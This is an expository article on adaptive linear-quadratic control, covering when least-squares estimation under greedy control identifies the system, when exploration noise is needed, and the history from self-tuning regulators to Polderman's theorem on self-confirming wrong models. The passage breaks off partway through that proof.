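# When least squares can learn a linear system under greedy control, and when exploration noise is needed

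## The system, the least-squares estimate and the greedy controller

Adaptive control deals with systems whose behaviour the controller has to learn while running them. In the standard test case, the state evolves linearly, the cost is quadratic and the disturbances are random. A formula gives the best controller when the system is known, so one approach to an unknown system is to estimate it by least squares from recorded states and inputs, then apply the controller that would be best if the estimate were exact. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, or greedy control.

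The greedy controller's inputs also determine the data available for the least-squares estimate. In some problems, these data are enough to identify everything the controller needs. In others, they don't determine a parameter that the best controller depends on, so the operator has to disturb the system on purpose to learn it, which worsens control performance.

### One state and one input

Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm or too cold at time t, and u(t) the amount of heating or cooling. The room follows

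x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t),

where a is the share of the deviation that persists to the next step, b is the strength of the heater, and w(t) is the weather: independent random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Each step costs q x(t)² + r u(t)², so both discomfort and fuel count. The linear-quadratic regulator problem, LQR for short, is to make the long-run average of this cost as small as possible. The weights q and r are known throughout; a and b are what a learner lacks.

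Suppose for the moment that a and b are known too. Write p x² for the part of all future cost that depends on the present state x. The best input then minimises

q x² + r u² + p (a x + b u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = kx, with the gain

k = −abp / (r + b²p).

Putting this input back into the expression has to return p x² again, which fixes p:

p = q + a²p − a²b²p² / (r + b²p).

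This is the scalar Riccati equation. For a = b = q = r = 1 it reduces to p² = p + 1, so p is about 1.618 and k about −0.618. With this feedback the state obeys x(t+1) = (a + bk) x(t) + w(t), where a + bk is about 0.382, so a disturbance shrinks to about 38 per cent of its size in one step. Without any input it would not shrink, since a = 1.

Completing the square in the same expression gives an identity that does a great deal of work later:

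q x² + r u² + p (a x + b u)² − p x² = (r + b²p)(u − kx)².

The noise adds pσ² to the expected value of p x(t+1)². The expected cost of a step is therefore pσ², plus (r + b²p) times the expected square of u − kx, plus a difference between successive values of p x² that cancels when summed over time. The best possible average cost is pσ², and any departure from u = kx adds a loss proportional to its square. The gain −1 in the example gives a check. It cancels the state at each step, so x equals the latest disturbance and the average cost is 2σ² per step, against the optimal 1.618σ². The difference, 0.382σ², equals 2.618 times the squared gain error, 0.382², times the mean square of x, σ².

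With n state variables and m inputs, x and u become vectors and the model reads x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t). The cost of a step is x'Qx + u'Ru, where the prime marks a transpose. The formulas keep their shape:

P = Q + A'PA − A'PB (R + B'PB)⁻¹ B'PA

K = −(R + B'PB)⁻¹ B'PA

A fixed gain K has a finite average cost exactly when all eigenvalues of the closed-loop matrix A + BK are smaller than one in absolute value (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019, *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*). The theory assumes that at least one such gain exists, a property called stabilisability. The square-completion identity still holds, with R + B'PB in place of r + b²p. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) shows that the identity needs only this sum to be positive definite, so some inputs may have zero cost.

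### Estimating the system

Now drop the assumption that a and b are known. Least squares picks the values that minimise the sum of (x(t+1) − a x(t) − b u(t))² over the data. Let X be the sum of x(t)², U the sum of u(t)², and C the sum of x(t)u(t). Setting both derivatives to zero leaves two equations for the estimates â and b̂:

â X + b̂ C = sum of x(t+1) x(t)

â C + b̂ U = sum of x(t+1) u(t)

They have a unique solution exactly when XU − C² is not zero. The general case stacks state and input into one vector z = (x, u), the regressor, and collects the sum of zz' over time into the information matrix V. In the scalar problem V has the rows (X, C) and (C, U). Writing Θ for A and B side by side, the estimate is the sum of x(t+1)z(t)' multiplied by V⁻¹. Since x(t+1) = Θz(t) + w(t), the true Θ drops out when one subtracts it, and what remains is the error:

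estimate − Θ = (sum of w(t) z(t)') V⁻¹.

Suppose first that all the regressors were fixed in advance and that the noise is scalar with variance σ². The least-squares error along a unit direction v then has variance σ² v'V⁻¹v, which equals σ²/λ if v is an eigenvector of V with eigenvalue λ. The variance is therefore largest along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, the direction in which the regressors have varied least.

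Under feedback, each input depends on past noise, so the regressors are not fixed in advance. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, handle this by bounding the error by a product of two factors. The first is the noise sum multiplied by the inverse square root of V. Large regressors increase both the noise sum and V, so the square of this factor grows at most logarithmically with the size of the data. The second is one over the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of V, and it mainly determines how fast the error shrinks. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2023), in *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification*, therefore reduce the convergence rate of least squares, in many situations, to a question about that eigenvalue.

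Persistent excitation means that the smallest eigenvalue grows in proportion to time. More precisely, there is a constant c such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the eigenvalue exceeds cT after T steps, for every T beyond some burn-in time that depends on δ. (Some authors, and Tsiamis and colleagues in one passage, use the phrase more loosely for any unbounded growth.) *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), which studies systems in which the input also multiplies the state, proves the condition with c = 1/4. When the condition holds, the estimation error shrinks like one over the square root of T.

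Independent random inputs achieve this. If u(t) is pure noise with variance s², independent of the state, the expected value of C is zero, the expected value of U is s²T, and X grows at least as fast as T because the process noise keeps disturbing the state. However, running a plant on random inputs for long is undesirable.

### Greedy control and regret

The greedy controller solves the Riccati equation as though the current estimate were the true system, applies the resulting gain, and repeats this as data come in. Once the estimate is close enough for the gain to stabilise the real system, small errors add little loss, because the loss is quadratic in the gain error. Mania and colleagues bound it by a constant times the square of the error in A and B. A poor estimate, however, can produce a gain under which the state grows without bound. Exploration noise is a random term η(t) that the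 learner adds to the greedy input, u = Kx + η, only to make the data more informative.

Regret measures what learning costs. It is the total cost that the learner pays over a horizon of T steps minus the cost of the optimal controller that knows the system. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, take T times the best average cost as the benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, takes the lowest expected cost over exactly T steps, and shows that the two versions differ by no more than a constant. Summing the identity from the scalar problem gives the expected regret directly:

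expected regret = (r + b²p) × expected sum of (u(t) − k x(t))² + a boundary term,

where k is the true optimal gain and the boundary term depends only on the first and last states. The word "expected" matters here. The cost actually paid fluctuates with the noise, and Vignola and colleagues note that its standard deviation is of order √T even under the optimal controller, which would drown any slower growth. In expectation, the best achievable regret grows like log T in some problems and like √T in others.

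### What the feedback hides

Suppose the learner plays u = kx at every step with the same k. Then C = kX and U = k²X, so XU − C² is zero however long the run. V therefore has no inverse, and the formula for the error does not apply. The second equation for the estimates is k times the first, so the two equations determine only â + b̂k.

More data do not help, because the next state depends on a and b only through (a + bk)x. Two systems with the same closed loop under this gain therefore generate trajectories with the same probabilities. In the unit example, a = 1 and b = 1, and the gain k = −0.618 gives a closed loop of 0.382. The system a = 1.309, b = 1.5 has the same closed loop, because its stronger heater offsets its more persistent temperature. With q = r = σ² = 1, the two systems compare as follows.

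| System | Closed loop at gain −0.618 | Average cost at gain −0.618 | Its own optimal gain | Its best average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.382 | 1.618 | −0.618 | 1.618 |
| a = 1.309, b = 1.5 | 0.382 | 1.618 | −0.683 | 1.596 |

A learner whose estimate is (1, 1) while the truth is (1.309, 1.5) uses the gain −0.618 and observes states, inputs and costs that fit the estimate perfectly, so it has no evidence that another gain would be better. The loss is small, about 0.022 per step, but it never stops, and after 10,000 steps it comes to about 224 units of cost. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, recall from work of the 1980s that greedy quadratic control can settle on a wrong model.

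The smallest-norm solution, which software commonly returns when V has no inverse, does not help either. On the line â − 0.618 b̂ = 0.382 that solution is â = 0.276, b̂ = −0.171, which wrongly implies that the heater cools the room. The greedy gain for this estimate is about +0.049. On the real system, with a = b = 1, it gives a closed loop of 1.049, so the state grows without limit.

Identifiability under a controller, the property that fails here, means that the data the controller generates determine the unknown parameters uniquely. It can also fail for other reasons. For a run driven only by its starting state and inputs, *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) traces the failure, when the inputs are rich enough, to a mode of A that neither the starting state nor the inputs excite. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025)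 gives a rank test for such data, which requires the matrix of stacked states and inputs to have rank n + m. Process noise that affects every state variable excites every mode, but identifiability can still fail under feedback because the input is a fixed linear function of the state.

Feedback does not always prevent identification. In ARMAX models, the output depends on past outputs, past inputs and filtered noise. For these models, *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows that no probing signal is needed if the controller has a high enough order or a long enough delay, and that a sufficiently rich probing signal ensures identifiability in the remaining cases. The optimal LQR feedback, by contrast, has neither memory nor delay.

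In matrix form, the regressor under u = Kx is the identity matrix and K stacked on top of each other, times x. The information matrix has n + m rows but rank at most n, and the data reveal only A + BK. An invisible direction is a change (ΔA, ΔB) of the system with

ΔA + ΔB K = 0.

Simchowitz and Foster write the systems that cannot be distinguished from (A, B) as (A − ΔK, B + Δ), where Δ is any matrix of the shape of B. Without prior knowledge of the system, the parameters can therefore vary undetected in nm independent directions. For example, a pole balanced on a cart has four state variables and one input, so A and B have 20 unknown entries. The data determine 16 combinations of these entries and leave 4 free. Prior knowledge can remove some or all of this ambiguity. In the scalar problem, knowing b forces Δb = 0 and hence Δa = 0, so the data determine a.

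Liu gives the same notion a statistical form through Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with a parameter. For Gaussian noise in the scalar problem, the information per step about a change (Δa, Δb) is

(Δa + kΔb)² × (variance of x) / σ²,

and it vanishes exactly on the invisible line. Liu proves the equivalence for the matrix case and for a broad class of noise densities. Whether an invisible direction does any harm depends on whether the optimal gain changes along it, and between the two systems in the table it does.

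### Adding noise to the input

Let the learner in the unit example play u = −0.618x + η, where η is independent noise with standard deviation s. The expected contribution of one step to XU − C², once the state has settled, involves the matrix with the entries

- var(x) for the state,
- k var(x) for the cross term,
- k² var(x) + s² for the input.

The determinant of the information matrix is s² var(x), which is positive for every s > 0, so the matrix is invertible again and both parameters become identifiable.

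With σ = 1 and s = 0.1, the information is still lopsided, since the matrix has eigenvalues of about 1.64 and 0.0072. After 10,000 steps, the standard error is roughly 0.009 for the closed-loop coefficient a + bk and σ/(s√T) = 0.1 for b, about eleven times as large. An error of 0.1 is small enough to distinguish b = 1 from b = 1.5. By the regret formula, however, the noise adds 2.618 s² of regret per step, or about 262 over the run, which is more than the 224 that the wrong gain would have added on the other system over the same time.

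A greedy learner's gain varies slightly, and each change provides information because different gains produce different closed loops, but this information comes with regret. The information in the data along the invisible direction (−k, 1) is the sum of (u − kx)², whether the input deviates from the optimum because of deliberate noise or an error in the gain. Apart from the boundary term, the expected regret is 2.618 times the expected value of this sum. As the greedy gain approaches the optimum, new information and new regret both shrink toward zero. Cutting the standard error of b from 0.1 to 0.05 takes four times the information and raises the expected regret from about 262 to about 1,050.

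## Self-tuning regulators and the first conditions on least squares, 1973 to 1987

The trade-off between information and regret is mildest when the input is not penalised, and control engineers studied that case first. Their motive came from paper mills. A mill that guarantees a minimum weight per square metre has to aim above it by about three standard deviations of its output, so a smaller variance lets it aim lower and save pulp. In *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, Åström and Wittenmark (1973) analysed a controller that updates a least-squares estimate at every step and applies the feedback rule that would minimise the output variance if the current estimate were exact. In LQR terms, this is greedy control with input penalty r = 0.

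The designers knew that the simple regulator did not balance control against learning. Stochastic control theory can do so in principle, but Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, wrote that this required "exorbitant calculations". The simple regulator took about 30 lines of FORTRAN. By 1975 engineers had tried it on paper machines, a digester and an ore crusher, and one version had steered a supertanker for more than a year. The regulator worked, but theory still had to explain why.

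### Why minimum variance control tunes itself

Take the scalar system x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t) again, with r = 0. The Riccati equation reduces to p = q, and the optimal gain becomes

k = −a/b.

This gain sets the closed-loop coefficient a + bk to zero, so each state equals the latest disturbance. The gain depends only on the ratio a/b.

Suppose a greedy learner has settled on some gain k̂. Its estimates then satisfy â + b̂k̂ = 0, so the model predicts that the next state will be zero on average, whatever the present state. But the data determine the closed-loop coefficient a + bk̂, so in the long run least squares also forces â + b̂k̂ = a + bk̂. Both equations can hold only if a + bk̂ = 0, so k̂ = −a/b. Under any other gain, successive states stay correlated although the model predicts no correlation, and least squares has to revise the estimate.

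At the right gain, the data still fit a line of possible models, as in the LQR example. With a = b = 1, the gain is −1 and every model with â = b̂ fits, such as (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (0.2, 0.2). All of these models have the optimal gain −1, except (0, 0), which has none, so the learner doesn't need to know which model is true. The system a = 1.309, b = 1.5 was indistinguishable from (1, 1) at the LQR gain of −0.618, but at the gain −1 its closed loop is −0.191 rather than 0, so a learner who mistakes it for (1, 1) will discover the error. With a positive r, the greedy closed loop is ar/(r + b²p), which varies from model to model, so the argument fails.

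Åström's own scalar version fixes b̂ = 1 and estimates only a. If the true values are a = 1 and b = 2, the estimate of a can settle only at 0.5, which is wrong but gives the correct gain of −0.5.

The regulator can also reach the minimum variance gain when correlated noise biases the least-squares estimates. Suppose the disturbance is e(t+1) + c e(t), with e independent over time and |c| < 1. The regressor x(t) then correlates with the disturbance, and the estimate of a is biased however long the run. If the estimates converge to a stabilising gain, the least-squares equation still forces the covariance between successive states to zero. Write f for the closed loop a + bk. The covariance is proportional to (f + c)(1 + fc), so f is either −c or −1/c, and only f = −c is stable. That gives k = −(a + c)/b, which is the minimum variance gain for this noise. The bias in the estimate of a is what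 produces this gain. In Åström's simulation the gain was close to the best one after 50 steps.

For systems with longer memory, the standard model is

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + … + a_p y(t−p) + b₁u(t−1) + … + b_q u(t−q) + w(t),

which the literature calls ARX. Collect the past outputs and inputs in a vector φ and the coefficients in a vector θ, so that y(t) = θ'φ(t−1) + w(t). The minimum variance controller picks u so that θ'φ = 0 at every step. The information matrix V, the sum of φφ', then satisfies Vθ = 0. The invisible direction is θ itself, and moving along it multiplies all coefficients by a common factor, which leaves the controller unchanged. The controller does need b₁ ≠ 0 and a condition that engineers call minimum phase. With q = 2, the input contains the term −(b₂/b₁)u(t−1), so it would grow without bound if b₂ were larger than b₁ in absolute value. For the paper machine, with b₁ = 2.307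 and b₂ = −2.025, the ratio is 0.88.

The results above concern where the regulator can settle, and the two theorems of 1973 assume that the estimates converge. Proofs that the regulator behaves well came later, at first for the stochastic gradient rule, a simpler update than least squares. In *Self-Tuning Trackers*, Kumar and Praly (1987) call a regulator self-optimal if its average cost is minimal and self-tuning if its control law converges to the optimal one. Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines proved self-optimality for the gradient rule in 1981, and Becker, Kumar and Wei proved self-tuning in 1985. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) recount that the parameter estimates converge to a random multiple of the true vector, with a scale that depends on the noise in the particular run. This happens because each correction is a multiple of φ, and the controller has chosen u so that φ is perpendicular to the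 current estimate. The corrections therefore turn and lengthen the estimate but never pull it back toward the true scale.

### Inputs rich enough to identify a system

An engineer who wants the parameters themselves, for example to design a different controller later, needs a better input. The classical notion is sufficient richness. Kumar and Praly call a signal s(t) strongly sufficiently rich of order l if l is the largest number for which the sum of

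(s(t−1), …, s(t−l)) (s(t−1), …, s(t−l))'

over a window of fixed length stays above some fixed positive multiple of the identity matrix, wherever the window lies after some time. In other words, l successive values of the signal keep varying in all l directions.

A constant signal has order one, because two successive values are always equal. A sinusoid has order two, because sin ωt satisfies s(t) = 2cos(ω) s(t−1) − s(t−2), which makes three successive values linearly dependent, whereas two are not. The average of the 2 × 2 matrix for a sinusoid has eigenvalues (1 ± cos ω)/2. For a slow wave with ω = 0.1 these are 0.9975 and 0.0025, so the signal barely qualifies as order two. Each additional frequency adds two to the order. White noise is rich of every order.

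For ARX models without feedback, Hu and Ljung, in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, assume that the input is persistently exciting of order p + q, the number of unknown coefficients. They also assume that the system is stable, its two polynomials have no common factor and the input isn't strongly correlated with the noise. The scalar system has two unknowns, so one sinusoid meets the order condition and a constant input doesn't. The paper machine has p = q = 2, so the condition requires two frequencies. The order condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the scalar system, process noise keeps the state varying, so least squares can find both parameters even with a constant nonzero input. The rate at which disturbances die out gives a, and the average state bu/(1 − a) then gives b.

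Feedback violates the assumption about correlation because the input reacts to past noise. Sometimes, though, the control task itself makes the signals rich enough for least squares to learn the system. Kumar and Praly study a regulator that tracks a moving reference in a model with unknown noise coefficients. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the reference's order of richness is at least the sum of the degrees of the control and noise polynomials. A constant nonzero reference has only order one, so for that case they use a smaller estimator, which still self-tunes but leaves some noise coefficients unidentified.

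### The Lai–Wei condition

Richness, a condition on the input over windows of fixed length, guarantees that information arrives at a steady rate. But a regulator produces less and less information per step as it settles down. Through the 1970s, it was not known whether least squares still converges in that case. In 1976, Ljung showed that it does if the learner chooses among finitely many candidate models and the smallest eigenvalue of V grows without bound. Hu and Ljung recall that many researchers expected the same to hold for continuous parameters and that several tried to prove it.

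Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, settled the matter. Their theorem, as Chang and Lin (1995), in *Stochastic Regression Model with Heteroscedastic Disturbance*, restate it, lets each regressor depend on all earlier data, so it covers feedback. The noise must have mean zero given the past and a bounded conditional moment of some order above two. Write λmax and λmin for the largest and smallest eigenvalues of V. Least squares converges to the true parameters with probability one if

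λmin → ∞ and (log λmax) / λmin → 0.

The squared error is at most of the order of (log λmax)/λmin. Hu and Ljung call the condition on the logarithm necessary. The general theorem does fail without it, but in some particular models least squares converges even when the condition doesn't hold.

The logarithm comes from a short calculation. Let Δ be the error of the estimate. The quantity Δ'VΔ measures the error in units of the information collected, and a new observation z with noise w raises it by at most about w² z'V⁻¹z, where V already includes zz'. A determinant identity gives

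z'V⁻¹z = 1 − (det V before) / (det V after) ≤ log(det V after) − log(det V before).

Summed over all steps, the right-hand side telescopes to the logarithm of the final determinant, which is at most a constant times log λmax. So Δ'VΔ is of order log λmax. Since Δ'VΔ is also at least λmin times the squared length of Δ, dividing by λmin gives the theorem.

Persistent excitation requires λmin to grow in proportion to T. When states and inputs stay bounded on average, λmax grows at most in proportion to T, so the Lai–Wei condition only requires λmin to outgrow log T. For example, the Lai–Wei condition holds without persistent excitation when a = b = σ = 1, there is no input penalty, and the learner plays u(t) = −x(t) + η(t), where the exploration noise η(t) has the shrinking variance 1/(2√t). These variances add up to about √T. The state is then the latest disturbance plus a small term, and the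 information matrix has eigenvalues of about 2T and √T/2.

| Steps T | λmax | λmin | λmin / T | (log λmax) / λmin | Regret from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.029 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 200,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0038 | 10,000 |

Persistent excitation fails because λmin/T goes to zero, but the Lai–Wei ratio also goes to zero, so both parameter estimates converge. The error shrinks slowly, roughly like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps, compared with four times as many under persistent excitation. The ratio still goes to zero with less noise. If the variances add up to (log T)², it shrinks like a multiple of 1/log T, and the noise adds a total variance of about 190 over a million steps instead of 1,000. If they add up only to a multiple of log T, the ratio stays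 constant and the theorem no longer applies.

### How greedy control can stall in a static model

That borderline case is the one that greedy control produces on its own. Economists met it in a model without dynamics,

y(t) = α + βu(t) + w(t),

in which a policymaker wants y to be zero and knows neither α nor β. The ideal input is −α/β, and the greedy one is −α̂/β̂. Anderson (1976), writing with John Taylor, simulated the greedy rule. The input converged to the right value, as efficiently as under any other consistent rule, and one linear combination of the estimates was consistent. The simulations didn't confirm that α̂ and β̂ each converge. If they do, the authors concluded, the rate is of the order of 1/log t.

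This rate follows from a rough calculation. After t steps, the greedy input misses the ideal one by about σ/(β√t). The squared misses add up to about (σ²/β²) log t, and the learner has no other variation in u from which to estimate the slope. The variance of β̂ is therefore about β²/log t, so the standard error is still 27 per cent of β after a million steps. Here λmin is of order log t and λmax of order t, so the Lai–Wei ratio doesn't tend to zero. Taylor (1976), in *Methods of Efficient Parameter Estimation in Control Problems*, regarded such variances as unacceptable and proposed modified greedy rules that estimate better but control slightly worse. The loss in control grows with the number of parameters.

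Anderson and Taylor also conjectured that the greedy rule always finds the right input. *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) refuted this with a counterexample. According to *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017), the inputs in that counterexample can converge to the edge of the permitted range although the ideal input lies elsewhere.

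Such a failure can occur when α = 0, β = 1 and σ = 1, so that the ideal input is 0, and inputs must lie between −1 and 1. The learner tries u = 0 first and happens to observe y = 2. Next it tries u = 1 and observes a value near 1. The line through the two points slopes downward and reaches zero near u = 2, so the greedy rule picks the largest permitted input, u = 1, and again observes values around 1. The fitted line always passes through the first observation and the average of the later ones. With positive probability, that average stays between 0 and 2 forever, in which case the rule always chooses u = 1 and incurs a loss of 1 per step.

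In the unrestricted problem, the model predicts an output of zero, so a wrong input contradicts the model by producing an output that isn't zero on average. At the edge of the range, the model predicts 1 instead, and the data match that prediction. The self-correction of minimum variance control therefore depends on the learner being free to play the input its model recommends. Keskin and Zeevi show that learning can also fail with no boundary involved. In their model, which has one unknown parameter, greedy control can settle with positive probability at an input that gives no information about the parameter. They also prove that discarding old data on a suitable schedule can prevent this without forced exploration.

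### Logarithmic regret from rare probing

Lai in 1986, and Lai and Wei in 1987, removed the risk of stalling in the dynamic problem by adding short episodes of white-noise input at increasingly rare times and leaving the regulator greedy in between. They measured regret as the sum of (y(t) − w(t))², which is zero for the ideal controller. Singh, Mete and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Time Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Self-Tuning Regulation*, show that its expectation equals the usual regret, and give the 1987 result as

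lim sup (regret after T steps) / log T = σ²(p + q − 1).

No method can achieve a smaller constant asymptotically.

The scalar system, with p = q = 1, shows where the formula comes from. Its dynamics can be written as x(t+1) = b(u − kx) + w. If probing has already given a good estimate of b, the states are close to pure noise, so their squares add up to about σ²t, and the variance of the estimated gain is about 1/(b²t). The loss in a step is b² times the squared gain error times x², or about σ²/t. Summing over t gives σ² log T, which for σ = 1 is about 9 after 10,000 steps. In general, the controller depends on the p + q coefficients only up to a common factor, so it has p + q − 1 unknown gains, and each adds σ² log T to the total loss.

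The learner gets this rate even though λmin may grow very slowly, because the gain depends only on directions that the process noise excites at every step. The poorly excited direction is the common scale of the coefficients, and probing only has to provide enough information about that scale to keep b̂ away from zero and from the wrong sign. The √T in the table above comes from learning both parameters at a rate that the controller does not need.

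These were limit theorems, with no guarantee for any particular run length. Singh and colleagues proved the first finite-time bounds, for an algorithm they call PIECE. It begins with a long phase of probing and then, when the noise is bounded, starts further episodes of fixed length at the times exp(i²) for i = 2, 3, 4, …, which are about 55, 8,100 and 8.9 million. About √(log T) episodes start by time T, and the loss they cause is negligible next to log T. PIECE keeps two estimates of the gains. One uses only the probing data, and its squared error is at most of order (log N)/N after N probing steps. The other uses all the data and is far more precise, but it could be wrong. The algorithm uses the more precise estimate unless the two lead to clearly different inputs, and then it uses the one from the probing data. It also clips every input to a fixed range, calculated from a bounded set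 known to contain the true coefficients.

For bounded noise, the regret is at most (1 + ε′)σ²(p + q − 1) log T plus lower-order terms, with high probability. Here ε′ can be arbitrarily small, though smaller values make the constants larger, so the leading constant matches the one from 1987. For sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the bound is of order log³ T. The 2023 preprint by Singh, Kar and colleagues, *Finite Time Regret Bounds for Minimum Variance Control of Autoregressive Systems*, gave log² T for this case, which the published version corrects. The extra log factors arise because the largest disturbance in T steps grows with T, which loosens the bounds on outputs and inputs.

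In simulations, the clipping and the long first phase made a large difference. The table gives the average regret over 50 runs after 1,000 steps.

| System | Plain greedy control | Lai–Wei rule | PIECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper machine, p = q = 2 | 313 | 364 | 36 |
| p = q = 4 | 16,224,624 | 5,816 | 66 |
| p = q = 6 | 9,888 | 15,644 | 46 |

The greedy input divides by the estimate of b₁, so one early estimate near zero can produce a very large input. In the second system b₁ is only 0.28, and a few such inputs can dominate an average over 50 runs. The Lai–Wei rule estimated the coefficients more accurately than PIECE but had higher regret. Its asymptotic optimality helps little in the first thousand steps.

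Whether PIECE can achieve log T regret for unbounded noise remains open. The 1987 theorem covers such noise in the limit, so the extra logarithms probably come from the method of proof rather than the problem. Vignola and colleagues have since extended polylogarithmic regret, which grows like a power of log T, to a wider class of costs that leave some inputs unpenalised.

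## Greedy quadratic control can settle on a wrong model, 1979 to 1998

The self-tuning regulator of the 1970s did not penalize the input, which limits it to minimum-phase plants. Campi and Kumar (1996) point out in *Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System* that an input penalty eases this restriction (LQG, or linear-quadratic-Gaussian, is the LQR problem with Gaussian noise). Engineers therefore had a practical reason to hope that greedy control would also find the right gain when the input penalty r is positive. Between 1979 and 1986, a series of papers showed that in general it doesn't.

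### From slot machines to linear systems

The first counterexample concerned controlled Markov chains, systems that move randomly among a set of states with probabilities that depend on the controller's action. Van Schuppen (1994) recounts in *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems* that Mandl had imposed a condition under which only the true model is consistent with the data, so the greedy learner finds the best controller. In 1979, Borkar and Varaiya dropped this condition. They gave an example of a chain for which the estimate can converge to a false model, and the controller designed for that model performs worse than the best one.

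Polderman (1989), in *Adaptive control & identification*, illustrates the mechanism with two slot machines. A gambler plays each machine ten times, then always plays the one with the better record. If the better machine pays nothing in its ten trials and the other pays at least once, the gambler never plays the better machine again, so its record stays at zero. With winning probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, this outcome alone has a probability of about 2.5 per cent.

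In 1983 Kumar found the same failure in linear systems with quadratic cost, for a learner that chooses among a finite list of candidate models. Kumar (1984), in *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?*, argued that the success of minimum variance control was special to that cost. When the cost also penalises input variance, self-tuning fails in general, although it can still occur if the delay between input and output is long enough. In 1985 Lin, Kumar and Seidman analysed the case of a one-dimensional state, a quadratic cost and a particular estimation algorithm. They used Ljung's differential equation method, which replaces the noisy sequence of estimates with a smooth equation for its average motion, and looked for the points where the motion can stop.

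### An error that confirms itself

Take the unit example again, with a = b = q = r = σ² = 1. The best gain is −0.618 and the best average cost is 1.618. Suppose that a learner believes instead that a = 0.770 and b = 0.5, so that deviations fade by themselves and the heater is half as strong as it really is. (Before rounding, the believed a is 0.7696.) The Riccati equation for this model is

0.25p² + 0.158p − 1 = 0,

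so p = 1.709 and the greedy gain is −0.461. The learner expects a closed loop of 0.770 − 0.5 × 0.461 = 0.539. The real closed loop is 1 − 0.461 = 0.539. Each state is what the learner expects, apart from noise of the expected size, and the average cost is the expected 1.709. The loss compared with the best gain is 0.091 per step, or about 913 over 10,000 steps, and it continues for as long as the learner keeps this gain.

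There are many such models, and a short calculation finds all of them. Write f for the closed loop a + bk. A gain k is optimal for a model when rk + bpf = 0, which is the condition for the best input from the first section. The average cost of a gain with closed loop f is (q + rk²)/(1 − f²) times the noise variance, and for the optimal gain this factor equals p. With q = r = 1, combining the two formulas gives

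b = −k(1 − f²) / ((1 + k²) f) and a = f − bk.

If f isn't zero, a model's optimal gain and the closed loop it produces therefore determine the model. The real system has f = 1 + k, so substituting this into the formulas gives the self-confirming model at the gain k.

| Believed a | Believed b | Gain | Closed loop, believed and real | Average cost, believed and real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.817 | 0.087 | −0.200 | 0.800 | 2.889 |
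| 0.770 | 0.500 | −0.461 | 0.539 | 1.709 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 |
| 2.073 | 2.341 | −0.800 | 0.200 | 1.708 |
| −1.538 | −0.692 | −1.500 | −0.500 | 4.333 |

The real system is stable for gains between −2 and 0, and every gain in this range except −1 belongs to exactly one such model. In the last row, the learned b has the wrong sign, so the heater cools the room in that model. The model also has a warm room turning cold by itself at the next step, and the two errors cancel.

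None of the false models has a lower cost than the truth. Whenever a model confirms itself, the cost it predicts is the cost its gain really incurs, and no gain can beat the best one. So a model that makes the system look too easy to control can't confirm itself. A learner in the unit example might believe in the system a = 1.309, b = 1.5 from the first section, whose best average cost is only 1.596. It would use the gain −0.683 and expect a closed loop of 0.285, but it would find 0.317, at a cost of 1.630 per step. The discrepancy would exceed two standard errors after about 3,400 steps. No such discrepancy appears when truth and belief are reversed, as in the first section.

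### Polderman's theorem

Polderman's *On the necessity of identifying the true parameter in adaptive LQ control* (1986) showed that the difficulty also arises beyond the scalar case. It considers a noise-free system whose state the controller observes, and compares two sets of models. Here K(A, B) is the optimal gain for the model (A, B), and (A₀, B₀) is the real system.

- G contains the models that confirm themselves, those with A + BK(A, B) = A₀ + B₀K(A, B).
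- H contains the models with the right gain, those with K(A, B) = K(A₀, B₀).

When a learner's estimate lies in G, the observed states exactly match the estimate's predictions. Polderman (1986) writes in *A note on the structure of two subsets of the parameter space* that "we will never change our minds about the system parameters." The same note proves that G and H are smooth surfaces of dimensions nm and n². These dimensions add up to the number of unknown entries in A and B, so one would expect the surfaces to meet only at isolated points. For the pole on a cart, with 20 unknown entries, G has dimension 4 and H has dimension 16.

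For quadratic costs, Polderman proves that when A₀ is nonsingular, the true system is the only model in both G and H. In minimum variance control, by contrast, G lies inside H, so every self-confirming model has the right gain and greedy control can succeed without the true parameters. Polderman's proof has four steps.

**No model in G has a lower optimal cost than the true system.** Let (A, B) be a model in G with Riccati solution P. If the learner applies this model's optimal gain to the real system from a starting state x, the states and inputs match the model's predictions, so the total cost is x'Px. The lowest possible cost on the real system is x'P₀x, where P₀ is the true system's Riccati solution. Hence x'Px ≥ x'P₀x for every x.

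**Models in both sets have the same Riccati solution as the true system.** If (A, B) is also in H, the two systems share the gain K₀ and the closed loop under it. Exchanging their roles in the comparison then gives x'P₀x ≥ x'Px. Both inequalities hold for every x, so P = P₀.

**The optimality condition becomes an equation for B alone.** The matrix version of rk + bpf = 0 is B'PF + RK = 0, where F is the closed-loop matrix. Models in both sets share P₀, F and K₀ with the real system, so B and B₀ satisfy the same equation, and subtracting one from the other leaves

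(B − B₀)'P₀F = 0.

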